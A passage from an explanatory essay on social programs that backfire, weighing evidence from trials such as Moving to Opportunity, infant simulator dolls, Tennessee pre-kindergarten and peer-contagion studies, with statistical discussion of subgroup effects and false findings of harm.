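But this explanation doesn't fit the results closely. Mindfulness lessons teach pupils to observe their feelings, not to diagnose them, so the small harm in MYRIAD may have come from dwelling on unhappy thoughts. A mistaken belief about having a disorder doesn't obviously explain the most lasting damage in WISE Teens, which was to relationships with parents. Learning about symptoms also didn't seem to harm the trauma survivors in the Amsterdam debriefing trial.

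The null results are evidence against a strong version of the hypothesis. If hearing about mental health commonly made healthy pupils ill, large trials should find average harm more often than they do. A weaker version could still be true, in which the lessons mislead a minority of pupils and help a few others, because the two effects might cancel out in the average.

Higher symptom scores are ambiguous because the pupils may only have become better at noticing their feelings, like the debriefed researchers in Uganda. Foulkes and Andrews present their idea as something for researchers to test. Researchers could, for example, randomly assign classes to two versions of a course that teach the same ways of coping, with only one version describing disorders and their symptoms. They could then ask pupils whether examples of everyday unhappiness were signs of illness, and check whether those who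 said yes more often also began to avoid more of ordinary school life.

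## How does help turn into harm?

Teaching pupils to see ordinary distress as a disorder is one way that help could do harm. Earlier cases suggested others, such as sending troubled boys to summer camp together, or having people retell a trauma and stop while they are still frightened. A controlled trial can show that a program did harm without showing how, because it compares the whole program with whatever the control group got. Researchers have had to infer the mechanism from other evidence, which is good in some cases and very limited in others.

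### Peer contagion

Peer contagion is the spread of problem behaviour among young people whom a program brings together. Thomas Dishion came to the idea through his trial of the Adolescent Transitions Program, which was funded by the National Institute on Drug Abuse and described in its newsletter article *Grouping High-Risk Youths for Prevention May Harm More Than Help* (Williams, 2003). The trial enrolled 158 youths aged 11 to 14 whose parents reported several warning signs, such as friends who used drugs. Some youths met in groups for 12 weeks, some had parents who met in groups, and some families did both. The controls got either materials to study alone or nothing. The youth groups used discussion and role play to teach skills such as managing emotions and refusing drugs. Dishion hoped that the approval of other teenagers would reinforce good behaviour.

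At the end of the program, parents and children in all the treated groups were getting along better. A year later, the youths who had met in groups said they smoked more, and their teachers reported more problem behaviour. After three years, these youths reported twice as much tobacco use as the others, and teachers' reports of delinquency were 75 percent higher. Poulin, Dishion and Burraston found that the groups especially affected youths who had begun with little delinquency. Videotapes suggested that the harm arose during breaks and before and after sessions, when youths approved of each other's talk about breaking rules.

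This is the best-known evidence for peer contagion, and it is weaker than it looks. Weiss, Caron and colleagues (2005), in *Iatrogenic Effects of Group Treatment for Antisocial Youth*, point out that Dishion's team formed the hypothesis after seeing the data. The difference in delinquency was only marginally significant after two and three years, and parents' reports after one year showed no significant effect. Dishion's team had also added a second control group without random assignment. Williams writes that breath tests confirmed the smoking, but Weiss and colleagues, who asked Dishion, report that the difference in breath tests was in the same direction but not significant.

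Weiss and colleagues also doubt that a weekly meeting could matter much. Teenagers spend about a third of their waking hours with peers, or more than 35 hours a week, and those at risk of delinquency probably have delinquent friends already. They pooled 66 studies of treatment for conduct problems and found that treatments with a peer group came out worse than no treatment 8 percent of the time, compared with 12 percent for treatments without one. Only one of their 18 tests gave any support to peer contagion, about what chance would produce.

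That is good evidence against a general ban on group therapy. It applies less to a youth club, because 87 percent of the group treatments used behavioural techniques, generally skills training. The reviewers also saw signs that unfavourable results were missing from the published studies.

Gottfredson looked directly at what happens in less structured settings. Her team randomly assigned 447 pupils from five middle schools to an after-school program or to a monthly recreational event. The program had no significant effect on behaviour. Observers also recorded about 3,000 five-minute intervals and noted how other pupils responded to misbehaviour. Just over half of the responses encouraged it during lessons and academic work, compared with about seven in ten during recreation and snack time. There was also more violence when activities had less structure. The observations show that pupils encourage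 each other's misbehaviour, but not that this makes them behave worse later. Gottfredson acknowledges that the link between violence and less structure could also arise because violence disrupts organised activities.

A better test of grouping's effect is to give the same program in groups and individually. *Substance Use Outcomes from Two Formats of a Cognitive-Behavioral Intervention* (Lochman, Boxmeyer and colleagues, 2021) reports a trial with 360 aggressive ten-year-olds in 20 schools, which were randomly assigned to use either groups of six or individual sessions. Over the next six years, substance use rose more slowly with individual sessions among children who had poor self-control, and more slowly with group sessions among those with better self-control. The trial had no untreated group, so it can't show whether either format did harm. It does suggest that grouping is a risk for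 some children and not for others, but this finding needs caution because a similar pattern for aggressive behaviour in the same project had disappeared after four years.

Peer contagion also can't explain every harmful program. Welsh and Rocque collected crime prevention programs with significant harmful effects. All four programs for juveniles used groups, but five of the 15 for adults worked with one person at a time. People can therefore do worse after a program in which they never met another offender. We can't tell from these counts whether groups are riskier, because Welsh and Rocque did not count how many harmless programs used them.

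### Attraction to the thing warned against

Some programs try to put people off something by having them experience part of it. In Perth, Australia, girls aged 13 to 15 looked after a doll that imitated a baby's feeding and sleeping patterns for 64 hours, roughly a weekend. The broken nights and ruined social life were meant to make them careful to avoid pregnancy. According to The Lancet's press release *Baby simulator programme may make teenage girls more, not less, likely* (2016), schools in 89 countries were using similar programs.

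*Efficacy of infant simulator programmes to prevent teenage pregnancy* (Brinkman, Johnson and colleagues, 2016) reports a trial that randomly assigned 57 schools to use the dolls or provide ordinary health education. The trial followed 2,834 girls to the age of 20 through hospital and abortion clinic records. Eight percent of the girls in the doll schools had given birth, compared with 4 percent of the controls, and 9 percent had ended their first pregnancy by abortion, compared with 6 percent. After adjustment for differences between the groups, the risk of pregnancy was 1.36 times as high in the doll schools (confidence interval 1.10 to 1.67).

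This trial is stronger evidence of harm than most of the cases so far because it was large, lasted for years and did not rely on the girls' own reports. It is still only one trial, and the explanations for its result are guesses. Barclay (2016), in *Use of infant simulators does not reduce teenage pregnancies*, reports other researchers' suggestions that some girls may have enjoyed the attention they got with the doll and that others may have decided a real baby would be easier. Finckenauer similarly thought the prison visits at Rahway might have made the prisoners look glamorous. Nobody has tested these explanations, for example by asking girls before and after the weekend how soon they wanted a child.

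### Displacement of something better

A program does harm if it takes up time that people would otherwise have spent in a better way. Tennessee offers a year of pre-kindergarten, or school for four-year-olds, mainly to children from low-income families. They attend for at least five and a half hours a day, in classes of up to 20 with a licensed teacher. In 2009 and 2010, 79 sites had more applicants than places and admitted children by lottery. *Effects of a Statewide Prekindergarten Program on Children’s Achievement and Behavior* (Durkin, Lipsey and colleagues, 2022) followed 2,990 of the applicants through sixth grade, when most were about 12.

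Tennessee's voluntary prekindergarten program seemed to work at first. Children who attended entered kindergarten ahead of the others, and *Impact of the Tennessee Voluntary Prekindergarten Program on Children's Literacy* (Pion and Lipsey, 2022) found the same in a separate sample from across the state. The gains were largest in literacy and smallest in language. By the end of kindergarten, the control group had mostly caught up. By third grade the control group was ahead in mathematics and science, and by sixth grade its lead had grown and extended to reading. The children who had attended also broke school rules more often, and 11.7 percent of them were in special education, compared with 8.4 percent of those who had not.

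The differences in test scores are the most reliable finding. They barely changed when the researchers filled in missing data with estimates, but the differences in special education and serious misbehaviour shrank and were no longer statistically significant. More special education isn't necessarily a harm, either. Most of the classes were in elementary schools, so staff had an extra year to notice children with difficulties, and children tend to keep their special education status once they have it.

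The program mostly replaced care at home. The researchers interviewed the parents of 306 children who did not attend. Sixty-three percent of these children had been at home with a parent, a relative or someone else, and about a third had gone to a private centre or to Head Start, the federal preschool program.

Durkin and colleagues suggest that the classes concentrated on a limited set of skills, such as knowing the 26 letters, which other children soon learn anyway. That could explain why the control group caught up, but not why it later did better. To explain the bad behaviour, they suggest that a teacher with 20 four-year-olds has to control them constantly, which may give the children less practice in controlling themselves. They admit that this is speculative. In The Hechinger Report's *A state funded pre-K program led to significantly negative effects*, Dale Farran, one of the researchers,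 says more bluntly that the kinds of pre-kindergarten poor children get are bad for them in the long run.

If displacement is the explanation, the effect of preschool should depend on what it replaces, and other studies fit this fairly well. In a Boston lottery, nearly all the children who missed their first choice went to another preschool, and they did as well in third grade as the children who got theirs. The Perry and Abecedarian projects, two small early experiments with lasting benefits, served very disadvantaged children who had few stimulating alternatives. But these programs also differed in quality, intensity and date, so the comparison is only suggestive. The Tennessee researchers found no significant difference in the quality of the two groups' later schools or teachers, so worse schooling after preschool does not appear to explain the harm.

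The Tennessee result is therefore good evidence that one state's program lowered test scores, but weak evidence about why. It may not apply to the program today, because the early findings contributed to a 2016 law meant to raise the program's quality, according to Chalkbeat's *Students who were part of Tennessee pre-K program continue to trail peers*.

### Poor delivery

The idea may be sound but the staff carry it out badly. Project Greenlight, which New York ran for men about to leave prison, is a common example. In eight weeks of intensive classes, staff taught the men to think before acting and helped them prepare for work, housing and family life. James Wilson and Robert Davis reported in 2006 that a year after release the participants had done worse than two comparison groups on several measures of reoffending. The thinking-skills course was designed for small groups over several months,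 but Greenlight shortened it and taught it in much larger classes. Wilson and Davis suspected that the content, design and delivery had all contributed.

Bad teaching explains why a course would do no good, but why the course would lead to more arrests than no course at all is less clear, unless it also frustrated the men or disrupted their other preparations for release.

Gottfredson studied a school program in Charleston, South Carolina, that randomly assigned 1,161 pupils to extra counselling and tutoring or to a control group. The treated pupils reported more drug use overall, and the gap was largest in one school, at about half a standard deviation. In that school, 30 percent of the treated pupils left, compared with 17 percent of the controls. Staff there had met pupils less often than staff elsewhere and could not state the principles they were supposed to follow. This is consistent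 with poor delivery causing the harm, but the evidence comes from one school out of seven, and Gottfredson found it hard to imagine how occasional tutoring could make pupils drop out.

Weiss and colleagues describe an older experiment in a juvenile court that gives better evidence. The researchers randomly assigned young offenders to a volunteer mentor, a volunteer tutor, volunteer-led group counselling, or ordinary probation. Each volunteer program did worse than ordinary probation on one of four measures. The volunteers had attended only two training meetings. Since the mentors and tutors did as badly as the group counsellors, poor preparation is a more likely cause than peer contagion, though the trial had no better-trained volunteers for comparison.

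Attendance is a misleading guide to whether incomplete delivery caused harm. *London Education and Inclusion Project (LEIP)* examines a London program meant to keep teenagers from being excluded from school. Those who attended up to three-quarters of the sessions reported more exclusions than the controls, while those who attended more did not. An incomplete course may have unsettled the lower-attendance group, but teenagers heading for exclusion also miss more sessions.

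Welsh and Rocque blame poor delivery for the harm in five drug courts, which supervise offenders' treatment. They had little information about how these courts worked, and inferred this mainly from the fact that drug courts reduce reoffending on average. But a court could also have been badly designed, or its bad results could have been due to chance.

A program can also do harm when it is taught well. In Gottfredson's after-school trial, the leader who followed the drug prevention lessons most closely and got on best with the pupils also smiled and laughed at their stories about drugs. The program left pupils at that site more inclined than the controls to think that risky and illegal behaviour was common and acceptable. This might be a fluke, as Gottfredson says, but researchers saw the same pattern in another prevention program, where the teachers who followed the lessons most closely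 encouraged the most deviant talk and had the worst results.

### Labels and disappointed hopes

A program may also label people as troublemakers, leading them and others to act accordingly. Welsh and Rocque cite a study of young people in Montréal in which those the juvenile court supervised most intensively later committed more crime. The researchers thought that both labelling and peer contagion might be responsible. But courts don't assign supervision at random, and they may have given more of it to youths who were already getting worse. A fairer test of labelling would offer everyone the same tutoring, but randomly describe it to some as a homework club and to others as help for pupils at risk.

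The idea that help raises hopes that are later disappointed rests mainly on limited evidence from McCord's questionnaires. Both explanations are plausible, but neither is supported by a trial as good as the one for the dolls.

### Explanations after the fact

People can usually explain a result once they know it. If the dolls had reduced pregnancies, a sleepless weekend with one would have seemed a good explanation. To his credit, Dishion told Williams that his team had "hypothesized the opposite of what we found". But because the idea of peer contagion came from his trial's results, the same trial could not also test it.

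An explanation is more credible when it predicts something researchers have not yet examined. The most convincing way to test one is to assign the suspected ingredient randomly, as Lochman and colleagues did with groups and the Amsterdam researchers did with emotional retelling. Gottfredson has proposed such an experiment for peer contagion. Leaders would teach the same prevention lessons to two groups of pupils, but let one group talk freely and cheer each other's stories about drugs while discouraging this in the other. If the first group behaved worse, approval from peers and leaders would be the likely cause.

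Before a program starts, its designers often draw up a logic model, which lists the steps by which they expect it to work. In 2015 Chris Bonell and colleagues proposed that designers also write a "dark logic model", listing the steps by which the program could backfire. They suggested drawing on theories of how people respond to the institutions around them, on the results of similar programs, and on local people who can see where a plan might go wrong. They tried the method on an English youth program that appeared to have increased teenage pregnancy. But they already knew the result, so the exercise can't show that the program's designers would have foreseen it.

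A dark logic model for the dolls might have included these steps: a girl takes the doll out, friends and relatives make a fuss of her, she likes looking after it, and she comes to want a baby sooner. Researchers can check each step within weeks. If girls had come back from the weekend keener on early motherhood than girls in the control group, the schools could have stopped the program long before the first births.

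Writing the steps down in advance also makes it harder to invent an explanation afterward for whatever happens, but only if the designers commit to a few specific harms and say how they will measure them. Someone who lists twenty harms and tests each at the usual 5 percent significance level has about a 64 percent chance of finding at least one by chance, if the tests are independent and the program does nothing. Designers will also miss some harms, so a dark logic model can't replace the broad range of measures that McCord wanted.

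## Can a program help some participants and harm others?

The trial of group and individual sessions for aggressive children suggested that one format can suit some participants but not others. Moving to Opportunity, an American housing experiment, seemed to improve girls' mental health but damage boys'.

The US Department of Housing and Urban Development ran the experiment in Baltimore, Boston, Chicago, Los Angeles and New York. Between 1994 and 1998 it enrolled 4,604 families with children living in public or subsidised housing in very poor neighbourhoods. All had volunteered, and about three-quarters said they wanted to get away from gangs and drugs.

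A lottery divided the families into three groups. The low-poverty group got a voucher towards the rent on a private home. For the first year, they could use it only in areas with less than 10 percent poverty. Counsellors helped them search for a home. The traditional group got an ordinary voucher they could use anywhere. The control group got no voucher but could stay in public housing.

### The offer and the move

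*Experimental Analysis of Neighborhood Effects* (Kling, Liebman and Katz, 2007) reports that only 47 percent of families in the low-poverty group and 60 percent in the traditional group used their vouchers to move. Comparing only these families with the controls would be unfair because they differed from those who stayed, for example in being more often very dissatisfied with their apartments.

The researchers therefore compared everyone who got the offer with everyone who did not. This comparison preserves the random assignment, but it measures the effect of the offer, which understates the effect of moving. To estimate the effect of moving, they divided the effect of the offer by the share of families who moved. Obesity, for instance, was 4.8 percentage points less common among adults in the low-poverty group than among the controls. If the offer had no effect on the families who stayed,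 the 47 percent who moved must account for the whole difference, so moving reduced their obesity by 4.8/0.47, or about 10 percentage points.

About two-thirds of the controls also moved at some point, according to *Indirect effect, through aspects of neighborhood affluence and racial/ethnic composition* (Krasnova, Duncan and colleagues, 2026). Over the first several years, the average poverty rate was 33 percent in the low-poverty group's neighbourhoods and 45 percent in the controls'. The experiment therefore tested a moderate improvement in surroundings.

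### Better health, but no higher earnings

After about five years, adults in the low-poverty group had better mental health than the controls, by 0.08 standard deviations (0.02 to 0.14), but their earnings were no higher. The share of adults in work had risen from under 25 percent in early 1995 to over 50 percent in 2001, but it rose about as much in the control group, so the increase can't be credited to the vouchers.

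Ten to fifteen years after the lottery, adults who had been offered a voucher were less likely to have diabetes or extreme obesity and reported greater wellbeing, but they were still no more self-sufficient. Tax records later also showed no clear effect on earnings. Chetty, Hendren and Katz (2016), in *The Effects of Exposure to Better Neighborhoods on Children*, estimated that moving with a low-poverty voucher lowered adults' earnings by 4.7 percent, with a confidence interval that ruled out a gain above 12 percent.

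### Girls gained and boys lost

Kling and colleagues combined 15 health, risky behaviour and education outcomes for people aged 15 to 20 into one index. The table gives the effect of offering a low-poverty voucher on this index, in standard deviations. Positive numbers are improvements.

| Young people | Effect of the offer | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.018 | 0.025 |
| Girls | 0.136 | 0.034 |
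| Boys | −0.099 | 0.031 |
| Difference between girls and boys | 0.235 | 0.047 |

Girls in the low-poverty group were less distressed and anxious than control girls and used less marijuana. Boys were more likely than control boys to smoke and to have had a serious injury outside sport. The boys' mental health had not changed significantly at this stage.

That came later. Kessler, Duncan and colleagues (2014), in *Associations of Housing Mobility Interventions for Children in High-Poverty Neighborhoods*, studied adolescents aged 13 to 19 who had been no older than eight at the time of the lottery. An interview assessed whether they had had various psychiatric disorders in the past year. One was conduct disorder, a persistent pattern of aggression, theft or serious rule-breaking. These are the results for boys:

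| Disorder | Low-poverty group | Controls | Odds ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Major depression | 7.1% | 3.5% | 2.2 (1.2 to 3.9) |
| PTSD | 6.2% | 1.9% | 3.4 (1.6 to 7.4) |
| Conduct disorder | 6.4% | 2.1% | 3.1 (1.7 to 5.8) |

Boys in the traditional voucher group also had more PTSD than the controls, with an odds ratio of 2.7 (1.2 to 5.8). Among girls, 6.5 percent of each voucher group had major depression, compared with 10.9 percent of the controls. Conduct disorder was also rarer among girls in the traditional voucher group than among the controls.

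The journal later retracted the paper and published a corrected version. *Notice of Retraction and Replacement* (2016) reports that the researchers had failed to update some figures, and that the fall in girls' depression with the traditional voucher was not statistically significant. The probability of such a result by chance was 0.06, not 0.04, so the evidence had hardly changed. The boys' results were unaffected.

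### Why subgroup effects are hard to establish

Suppose researchers offer vouchers to the families of 100 girls and 100 boys, and use the same numbers as controls. Afterwards they count the cases of depression:

| | Voucher group | Control group | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Girls | 10 of 100 | 20 of 100 | −10 points |
| Boys | 20 of 100 | 10 of 100 | +10 points |
| All | 30 of 200 | 30 of 200 | 0 |

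The vouchers halved the rate among girls and doubled it among boys, but the average effect was zero. AI advice similarly helped strong businesses and hurt weak ones.

But splitting a sample also makes the results less precise. In this example, the standard error of the average effect is about 3.6 percentage points. It rises to 5 for girls or boys alone, because each estimate uses half the people, and to 7.1 for the difference between the girls' effect and the boys' effect, because that difference includes the error in both estimates. The difference is about twice as uncertain as the average, and the standard errors from the real experiment (0.025 and 0.047) have almost the same ratio. To detect a difference between two equal halves as reliably as an average effect of the same size, researchers need about four times as many people.

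They also need to test that difference directly. If the vouchers had reduced depression by 12 points among girls and 6 among boys, each with a standard error of 5, only the girls' result would be significant. But the 6-point difference between them would be smaller than its standard error of 7.1, so the vouchers might have helped both groups equally.

Researchers can also divide a sample by age, race, city, income and much else, and the results for a few groups will differ by chance. Naming the subgroups in advance prevents researchers from trying every division and reporting the most striking differences. It helps more if they also predict which group will do better, because a chance difference is less likely to match the prediction.

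### Does the boys' result pass?

Before examining the data, Kling and colleagues decided to analyse girls and boys separately. Some earlier findings had favoured boys, and the researchers had expected the opposite of what they found. Even so, chance is a poor explanation for the difference between the sexes, which was five times its standard error. When the researchers adjusted for the number of results they were testing, the girls' overall improvement remained significant but the boys' deterioration did not. The evidence that the offer harmed boys is therefore weaker than the evidence that it was better for girls than for boys.

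The data on the boys also had flaws. The researchers interviewed only some of the children in large families, and by chance the boys they chose from the low-poverty group already had more problems before the lottery. Of these boys, 23 percent had recently been suspended or expelled, compared with 15 percent of the control boys. The researchers adjusted for such differences, and the harm also appeared in arrest records for all the boys, including those not interviewed.

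The control boys also did surprisingly well. Only 13 percent had smoked in the past month, compared with 33 percent of boys from similar backgrounds in a national survey. They also had about half as many injuries as the control girls, although boys nationally have more injuries than girls. Kling and colleagues reasonably conclude that the harm was probably smaller than it looked. Because both voucher groups were compared with these same boys, the worse results in both are weaker evidence of harm than matching results from two separate trials would be.

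The 2014 results provide better support, because they concern mostly different children and the earlier findings had given the researchers a reason to expect a difference between the sexes. Kessler and colleagues tested that difference directly for six disorders. After they adjusted for the number of tests, it was significant for depression, PTSD and conduct disorder, but not for the other three. However, they added psychiatric disorders to the study only after it had begun, and they call their analysis exploratory. There were also few cases. They estimate that about ten boys in the control group had PTSD, compared with 44 in the somewhat larger low-poverty group.

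*Early-childhood housing mobility and subsequent PTSD in adolescence* (Norris, Wilson and colleagues, 2016) found that the experiment's shortened questionnaire could not diagnose PTSD directly. Kessler's team had instead used a model based on a survey of mostly older people to calculate each adolescent's probability of having had PTSD, then drawn random numbers to decide who counted as a case. The 2014 paper did not mention this.

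Norris and colleagues repeated the analysis hundreds of times with different random numbers and versions of the model, and the increase among boys usually remained significant. The result therefore didn't depend on one particular run, but these repetitions don't show that the model could identify PTSD in teenagers from poor city neighbourhoods.

Krasnova and colleagues analysed the same survey in 2026, combining the two voucher groups and leaving out Baltimore. They found that PTSD was 2 percentage points more common among boys offered a voucher (1 to 4), but found no change in major depression (−3 to 2). They didn't examine conduct disorder separately, and found no clear increase in a broader category that included it.

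The increase in boys' PTSD has therefore held up best, though its size is very uncertain. The increase in depression disappeared under a different but reasonable analysis. The increase in conduct disorder was strong in the 2014 paper but still needs confirmation.

### The children who moved young

The findings changed again when the children grew up. Chetty and colleagues used tax records to follow them into their twenties, and analyzed those who were under 13 at the time of the lottery separately from those aged 13 to 18.

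The younger children whose families got the low-poverty offer earned $1,624 a year more in their mid-twenties than the controls. For those who moved, the estimated gain was $3,477, or 31 percent. The younger children were also more likely to go to college. The older children earned $967 a year less than their controls, but most of the differences in this age group were not statistically significant. Moving as a teenager therefore brought no clear benefit and may have done some harm.

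This is also a subgroup effect, but it meets the standard better than the boys' result. A study of more than five million families who moved had already found that children gained more the younger they were when they moved, so Chetty and colleagues returned to the experiment with a specific prediction. They also ran a permutation test, in which they randomly shuffled the labels showing which families got which offer and repeated the analysis many times. Fewer than 1% of the shuffles produced a result as strong as the real one in any subgroup.

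Thirteen is only a convenient dividing line. The gains shrank steadily with age, and the researchers found no clear age at which the gains stopped. They suggest that moving disrupts a child's life but that each year in a better neighbourhood brings some benefit, so only children who move early benefit overall. The experiment can't confirm this, because children who moved younger also spent more of their childhood in the new area, and they may have gained more because moving is easier for younger children.

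*Moved to Opportunity* (Chyn, 2018), a separate study of public housing demolition, suggests that the benefits for children are not limited to this experiment.

Both young boys and young girls gained. This finding and the psychiatric results could both be true, although they seem to conflict. Only some of the children were in both studies. And if a move led to PTSD in a few boys in every hundred but improved the prospects of many others, boys' average earnings could still rise.

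### Why might boys have done worse?

Girls and boys moved to similar neighbourhoods and schools, so they must have responded to them differently. Interviews with 83 young people in Chicago and Baltimore gave no sign that boys felt like failures beside more successful classmates, the "relative deprivation" that Kling and colleagues first suspected. *Families Flourish* (2026), a review of housing and health, also cites research in which children in mixed-income developments did better than those in mostly poor areas.

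The upheaval of moving doesn't explain the difference well either. Families with girls moved slightly more often than families with boys, and the increase in boys' arrests for property crime appeared only in the third and fourth years after the lottery.

The interviews offered more support for explanations based on how the boys lived. Boys spent their free time on basketball courts and street corners, close to illegal activity, while girls tended to stay at home or go to malls. Control boys had often learned to avoid trouble by keeping to themselves, but fewer boys in the low-poverty group had. Some who had moved also described police harassment. Control boys saw more of stepfathers, uncles and their mothers' boyfriends, so moving may have left boys with less contact with men they relied on. These explanations are plausible, but they come from a few interviews that the researchers held to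 explain a result they already knew.

Krasnova and colleagues estimate that changes in neighbourhood wealth and racial make-up explain most of the increase in boys' mood disorders, but not the increase in PTSD, for which the evidence is stronger. The increase in mood disorders was only 1 percentage point, with an interval from −2 to 4, so there may have been no increase.

### Acting on a split result

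A housing authority can't offer a girl a better neighbourhood without also offering it to her brother. Kessler and colleagues suggest adding something to the program to protect boys, but nobody can say what to add until researchers know what harmed them.

Age is easier to act on, because an authority can prioritize families with small children. Chetty and colleagues calculate that those who moved young pay $394 more a year in federal income tax in their mid-twenties, which could eventually cover the extra cost of the low-poverty vouchers. A family with a six-year-old and a fifteen-year-old still faces a hard choice, but the evidence that the younger child would gain is much stronger than the evidence that the older one would lose.

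## How often do trials find harm, and how often is the finding wrong?

Famous cases like these can't show how common harm is, because people remember the programs that backfired. Estimating that requires counting all the trials, including the many with unremarkable results. Welsh and Rocque did this for crime prevention, using 15 systematic reviews from the Campbell Collaboration that covered 574 programs, from parent training to drug treatment in prison. Of the 645 effects on offending, 232 were significantly beneficial, 391 were null and 22, or 3.4 percent, were significantly harmful.

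Some of the 22 must be false alarms. If a program has no effect, a test at the usual 5 percent level will still find a significant harm 2.5 percent of the time, and a significant benefit equally often. So 645 programs with no effect would produce about 16 harmful results by chance, only six fewer than the 22 found. Even that difference could be luck, since 645 such programs would produce 22 or more harmful results about one time in eleven.

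But the programs were not all useless. If they had been, chance would have produced about 16 beneficial results as well as about 16 harmful ones, and there were 232 beneficial results. A program that works will hardly ever look significantly harmful by chance, so the number of false alarms is probably lower than 16. How much lower depends on how good the trials were at detecting real effects. The table shows what would produce the observed totals under three assumptions.

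| Real effects that trials detect | Programs with no effect | Programs that do harm | False findings of harm | Harmful programs missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 412 | 12 | 10 | 0 |
| 80% | 349 | 17 | 9 | 3 |
| 60% | 242 | 27 | 6 | 11 |

In the middle row, trials of the 349 programs with no effect wrongly find harm in about nine and benefit in about nine others. Trials of the 17 harmful programs correctly find harm in 13, and the remaining findings of benefit come from the 279 programs that work. On these assumptions, between about a quarter and a half of the findings of harm are wrong, and between 2 and 4 percent of the programs are harmful.

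This is too favorable to the studies because it treats chance as the only source of error. Only three of the 22 harmful results came from randomized trials. In the other 19 studies, the program may have taken people who were already more likely to offend.

### Where the harmful results cluster

False alarms should be spread across kinds of program roughly in proportion to the number of effects tested. Two of the seven Scared Straight results were significantly harmful, which would happen by chance about one time in 80 if the visits had no effect. Five of the 43 boot camp results were significantly harmful. If the camps had no effect, we would expect about one such result by chance, and five or more only about one time in 240. Drug courts also had five harmful results, but out of 154, and we would expect about four by chance if the courts had no effect.

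A cluster of harmful results can also arise by chance. Across 15 kinds of program, at least one cluster as unlikely as Scared Straight's could turn up as often as one time in six. The Scared Straight cluster is convincing because the other five results also all leaned towards harm.

The boot camp cluster is less likely than the other to be due to chance, but it is also less convincing. All five harmful results came from studies without random assignment, so they may reflect differences between the offenders being compared. Four other comparisons found significant benefits. Welsh, Zane and Mears (2024), in *Evidence-based policy in a new era of crime and violence prevention*, still list boot camps among the treatments that may cause harm, which is as strong a claim as the evidence supports.

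### Harm that the count would miss

Of the 22 harmful results, 15 came from dissertations and unpublished government reports, two from books, and five from journals. This doesn't prove that journals reject harmful results, because many of the beneficial and null results may also have been unpublished. But there is other evidence that unwelcome results go unreported. *Cause, Effect, and the Structure of the Social World* (Stevenson, 2023) cites an anonymous survey in which 43 percent of quantitative criminologists admitted to having left null results out of their reports.

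The first four trials of multisystemic therapy, which works with young offenders and their families, were all by the therapy's originator and found large reductions in reoffending. According to Stevenson, a later analysis of 15 trials found a small average benefit, along with signs that null and negative studies were missing. When the analysts adjusted for the missing studies, the benefit was close to zero, and missing studies could hide harm in the same way.

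Most trials are also too small to detect moderate harm. If a program raised reoffending from 30 to 35 percent, researchers would need about 1,400 people in each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the increase. Even the studies in which Welsh and Rocque found harm had, on average, only about 830 participants for adult programs and 660 for juvenile programs, with treatment and control groups combined.

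Follow-ups usually last six or twelve months, which can make the count of harmful programs too high or too low. In a Montréal program for disruptive boys, mothers of the treated boys reported more delinquency after three years than mothers of the controls. Teachers and the boys did not, and later follow-ups found no harm, so Welsh and Rocque left the program out. Other harms may appear only after follow-up ends. Price and Song (2016), in *The Long-Term Effects of Cash Assistance*, looked up the participants in a 1970s experiment four decades later and found that adults who had received extra cash for three or five years later earned an average of $1,800 a year less than the controls.

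The count also covers only offending, so it would miss a program that left people depressed but did not increase crime. It leaves out the Cambridge-Somerville study and Dishion's program for high-risk youths because neither was in the 15 reviews. The 3.4 percent figure is therefore best read as the share of known crime prevention results that look harmful, and the share of programs that actually do harm could be lower or higher.

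### Null results are normal

Null results outnumbered harmful ones by almost 18 to one in this count, and they are common elsewhere too. Stevenson argues that most limited reforms in criminal justice have little lasting effect. Her main evidence is a 2006 survey by David Farrington and Brandon Welsh of 122 randomized trials, each with at least 100 participants. Only 29 of the trials (24 percent) found a significant benefit, and 77 (63 percent) found any benefit, whether or not it was significant.

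Promising results also tend to disappear when other researchers repeat the trial. In Minneapolis, police were called back less often after arresting a domestic violence suspect than after giving advice or separating the couple. Many places then made arrest mandatory, but only one of six further trials found a significant benefit. A probation program in Hawaii that punished every violation with a short, immediate jail stay greatly reduced drug use, but trials at five other sites found no improvement over ordinary probation.

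Stevenson's explanation is that people's circumstances pull them back to the path they were already on. If that is right, the same family, neighbourhood and job market that undo the benefits of good programs should also limit the harm from a bad program that lasts a few weeks.

However, the survey can't show that most of the programs were useless, and its results are less bleak than Stevenson suggests. Many of the trials were small, as she acknowledges. If each had a 40 percent chance of detecting a useful effect, 29 significant benefits in 122 trials is about what one would expect if 57 percent of the programs worked and the rest did nothing. Stevenson argues that with even that chance of detection, at least 40 percent of the trials should have found a benefit, but that would follow only if every program worked. Unpublished failures would lower the 57 percent estimate.

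Stevenson's critics mostly accept the pattern but dispute what it means. In Vital City's *Is Transformational Change the Only Thing That Matters?*, Aaron Chalfin objects to judging programs by whether they transform lives. He points to modest but repeated benefits from summer jobs for teenagers, better street lighting and sending police to the places with the most crime. In a report by the National Criminal Justice Association, Stevenson answered that she had not ignored the policing trials and had called their effect small because the reviewers did.

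Vital City's *The Case for Optimism* argues that she relied on an old survey and overlooked dozens of newer trials with good results. But those examples come from newsletters that listed positive findings, so they can't show how often trials succeed.

Medicine is a better comparison, and most new ideas fail there too. Conversable Economist's *Pushback on pessimism about randomized controlled trials* (2024) quotes Sherry Glied's observation that fewer than 2 percent of drugs that academics investigate in preclinical trials are ever approved for sale. But a drug has to pass its trials before doctors can prescribe it, while many social programs reach thousands of people before anyone tests them.

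### Did a guaranteed income break up marriages?

The experiment that Price and Song followed up is better known for another reported harm. Between 1968 and the early 1980s, the US government tested a negative income tax, which pays poor families instead of taxing them. The payment is a guaranteed amount minus a fixed share of the family's earnings. With a guarantee of $3,800 a year and a reduction of 70 cents per dollar earned, a family earning $4,000 would get $3,800 − $2,800, or $1,000. The payment would fall to zero at earnings of about $5,430.

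The last and largest of the four American experiments took place in Seattle and Denver and tested 11 versions of this rule. The existing welfare program, Aid to Families with Dependent Children, gave almost nothing to couples. Critics had long accused it of encouraging fathers to leave, so supporters of the new tax hoped that it would keep families together. Cain and Wissoker (1988), in *Marital Breakups in the Seattle-Denver Income Maintenance Experiment*, set out the rules from which these annual payments follow, in 1971 dollars:

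| | Couple with two children, earning $4,000 | Mother with two children, no earnings |
|---|---|---|
| Existing welfare | $0 | $3,200 |
| $3,800 guarantee, 70-cent reduction | $1,000 | $3,200 |
| $5,600 guarantee, 50-cent reduction | $3,600 | $5,000 |

The less generous plan should have favoured marriage, because it gave the couple extra money while they stayed together but gave the wife no more than ordinary welfare if she left. The more generous plan could have either strengthened or weakened the marriage, because it eased the couple's money troubles but also made leaving more affordable.

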